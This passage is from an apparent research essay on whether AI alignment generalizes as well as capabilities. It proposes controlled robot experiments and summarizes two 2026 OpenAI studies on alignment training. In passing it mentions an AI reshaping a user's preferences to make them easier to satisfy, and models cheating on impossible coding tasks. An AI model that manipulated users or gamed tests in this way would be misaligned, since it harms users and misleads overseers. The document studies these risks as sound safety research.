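The second row comes closest to Soares's claim that an AI can know what people value without wanting it. The experimenter should check that the reward module responds to the desk's position in the offices used in training, to rule out the possibility that the module is generally unable to use the latent state.

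The comparison is still unfair to the reward module, which gets only hints while the transition module gets the actual next state. One remedy is to keep the robot still, so that it can learn about the waxed floor only by watching colleagues slip on it and about the goal only by watching colleagues deliver letters. If its predictions about the floor improved but its estimate of the goal didn't, unequal supervision would be a much less convincing explanation for the difference. In a further control, the colleagues would walk around at random, which shouldn't change the reward module.

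The robot must also be unable to influence the people it learns from. Kosoy proposes aligning an AI by having it learn the user's preferences, but warns that it could change the user to make those preferences more convenient. Her proposal therefore has the AI consider only the user's past behaviour. An experimenter can get the same protection by recording the colleagues' deliveries before the test.

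### Language models

Language models are closer to the thesis's conditions because they are competent in many fields, and two OpenAI studies from 2026 differ in how far they found alignment to generalize. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well or about AIs that behave badly, before their training in reasoning. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but mostly not in chats. On agentic tasks, their average scores were about the same as those of a copy that had seen neither set. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded good behaviour directly. When they did this only in health conversations, which made up 5% of the training, the model improved on 17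 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The contrast suggests that how far alignment generalizes depends strongly on how developers train for it, although the studies also differed in their models and data. Neither study compared how far alignment and capabilities generalize under the same shift. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluations may depend on the same underlying honesty that they trained, in which case the shift was smaller than it looks.
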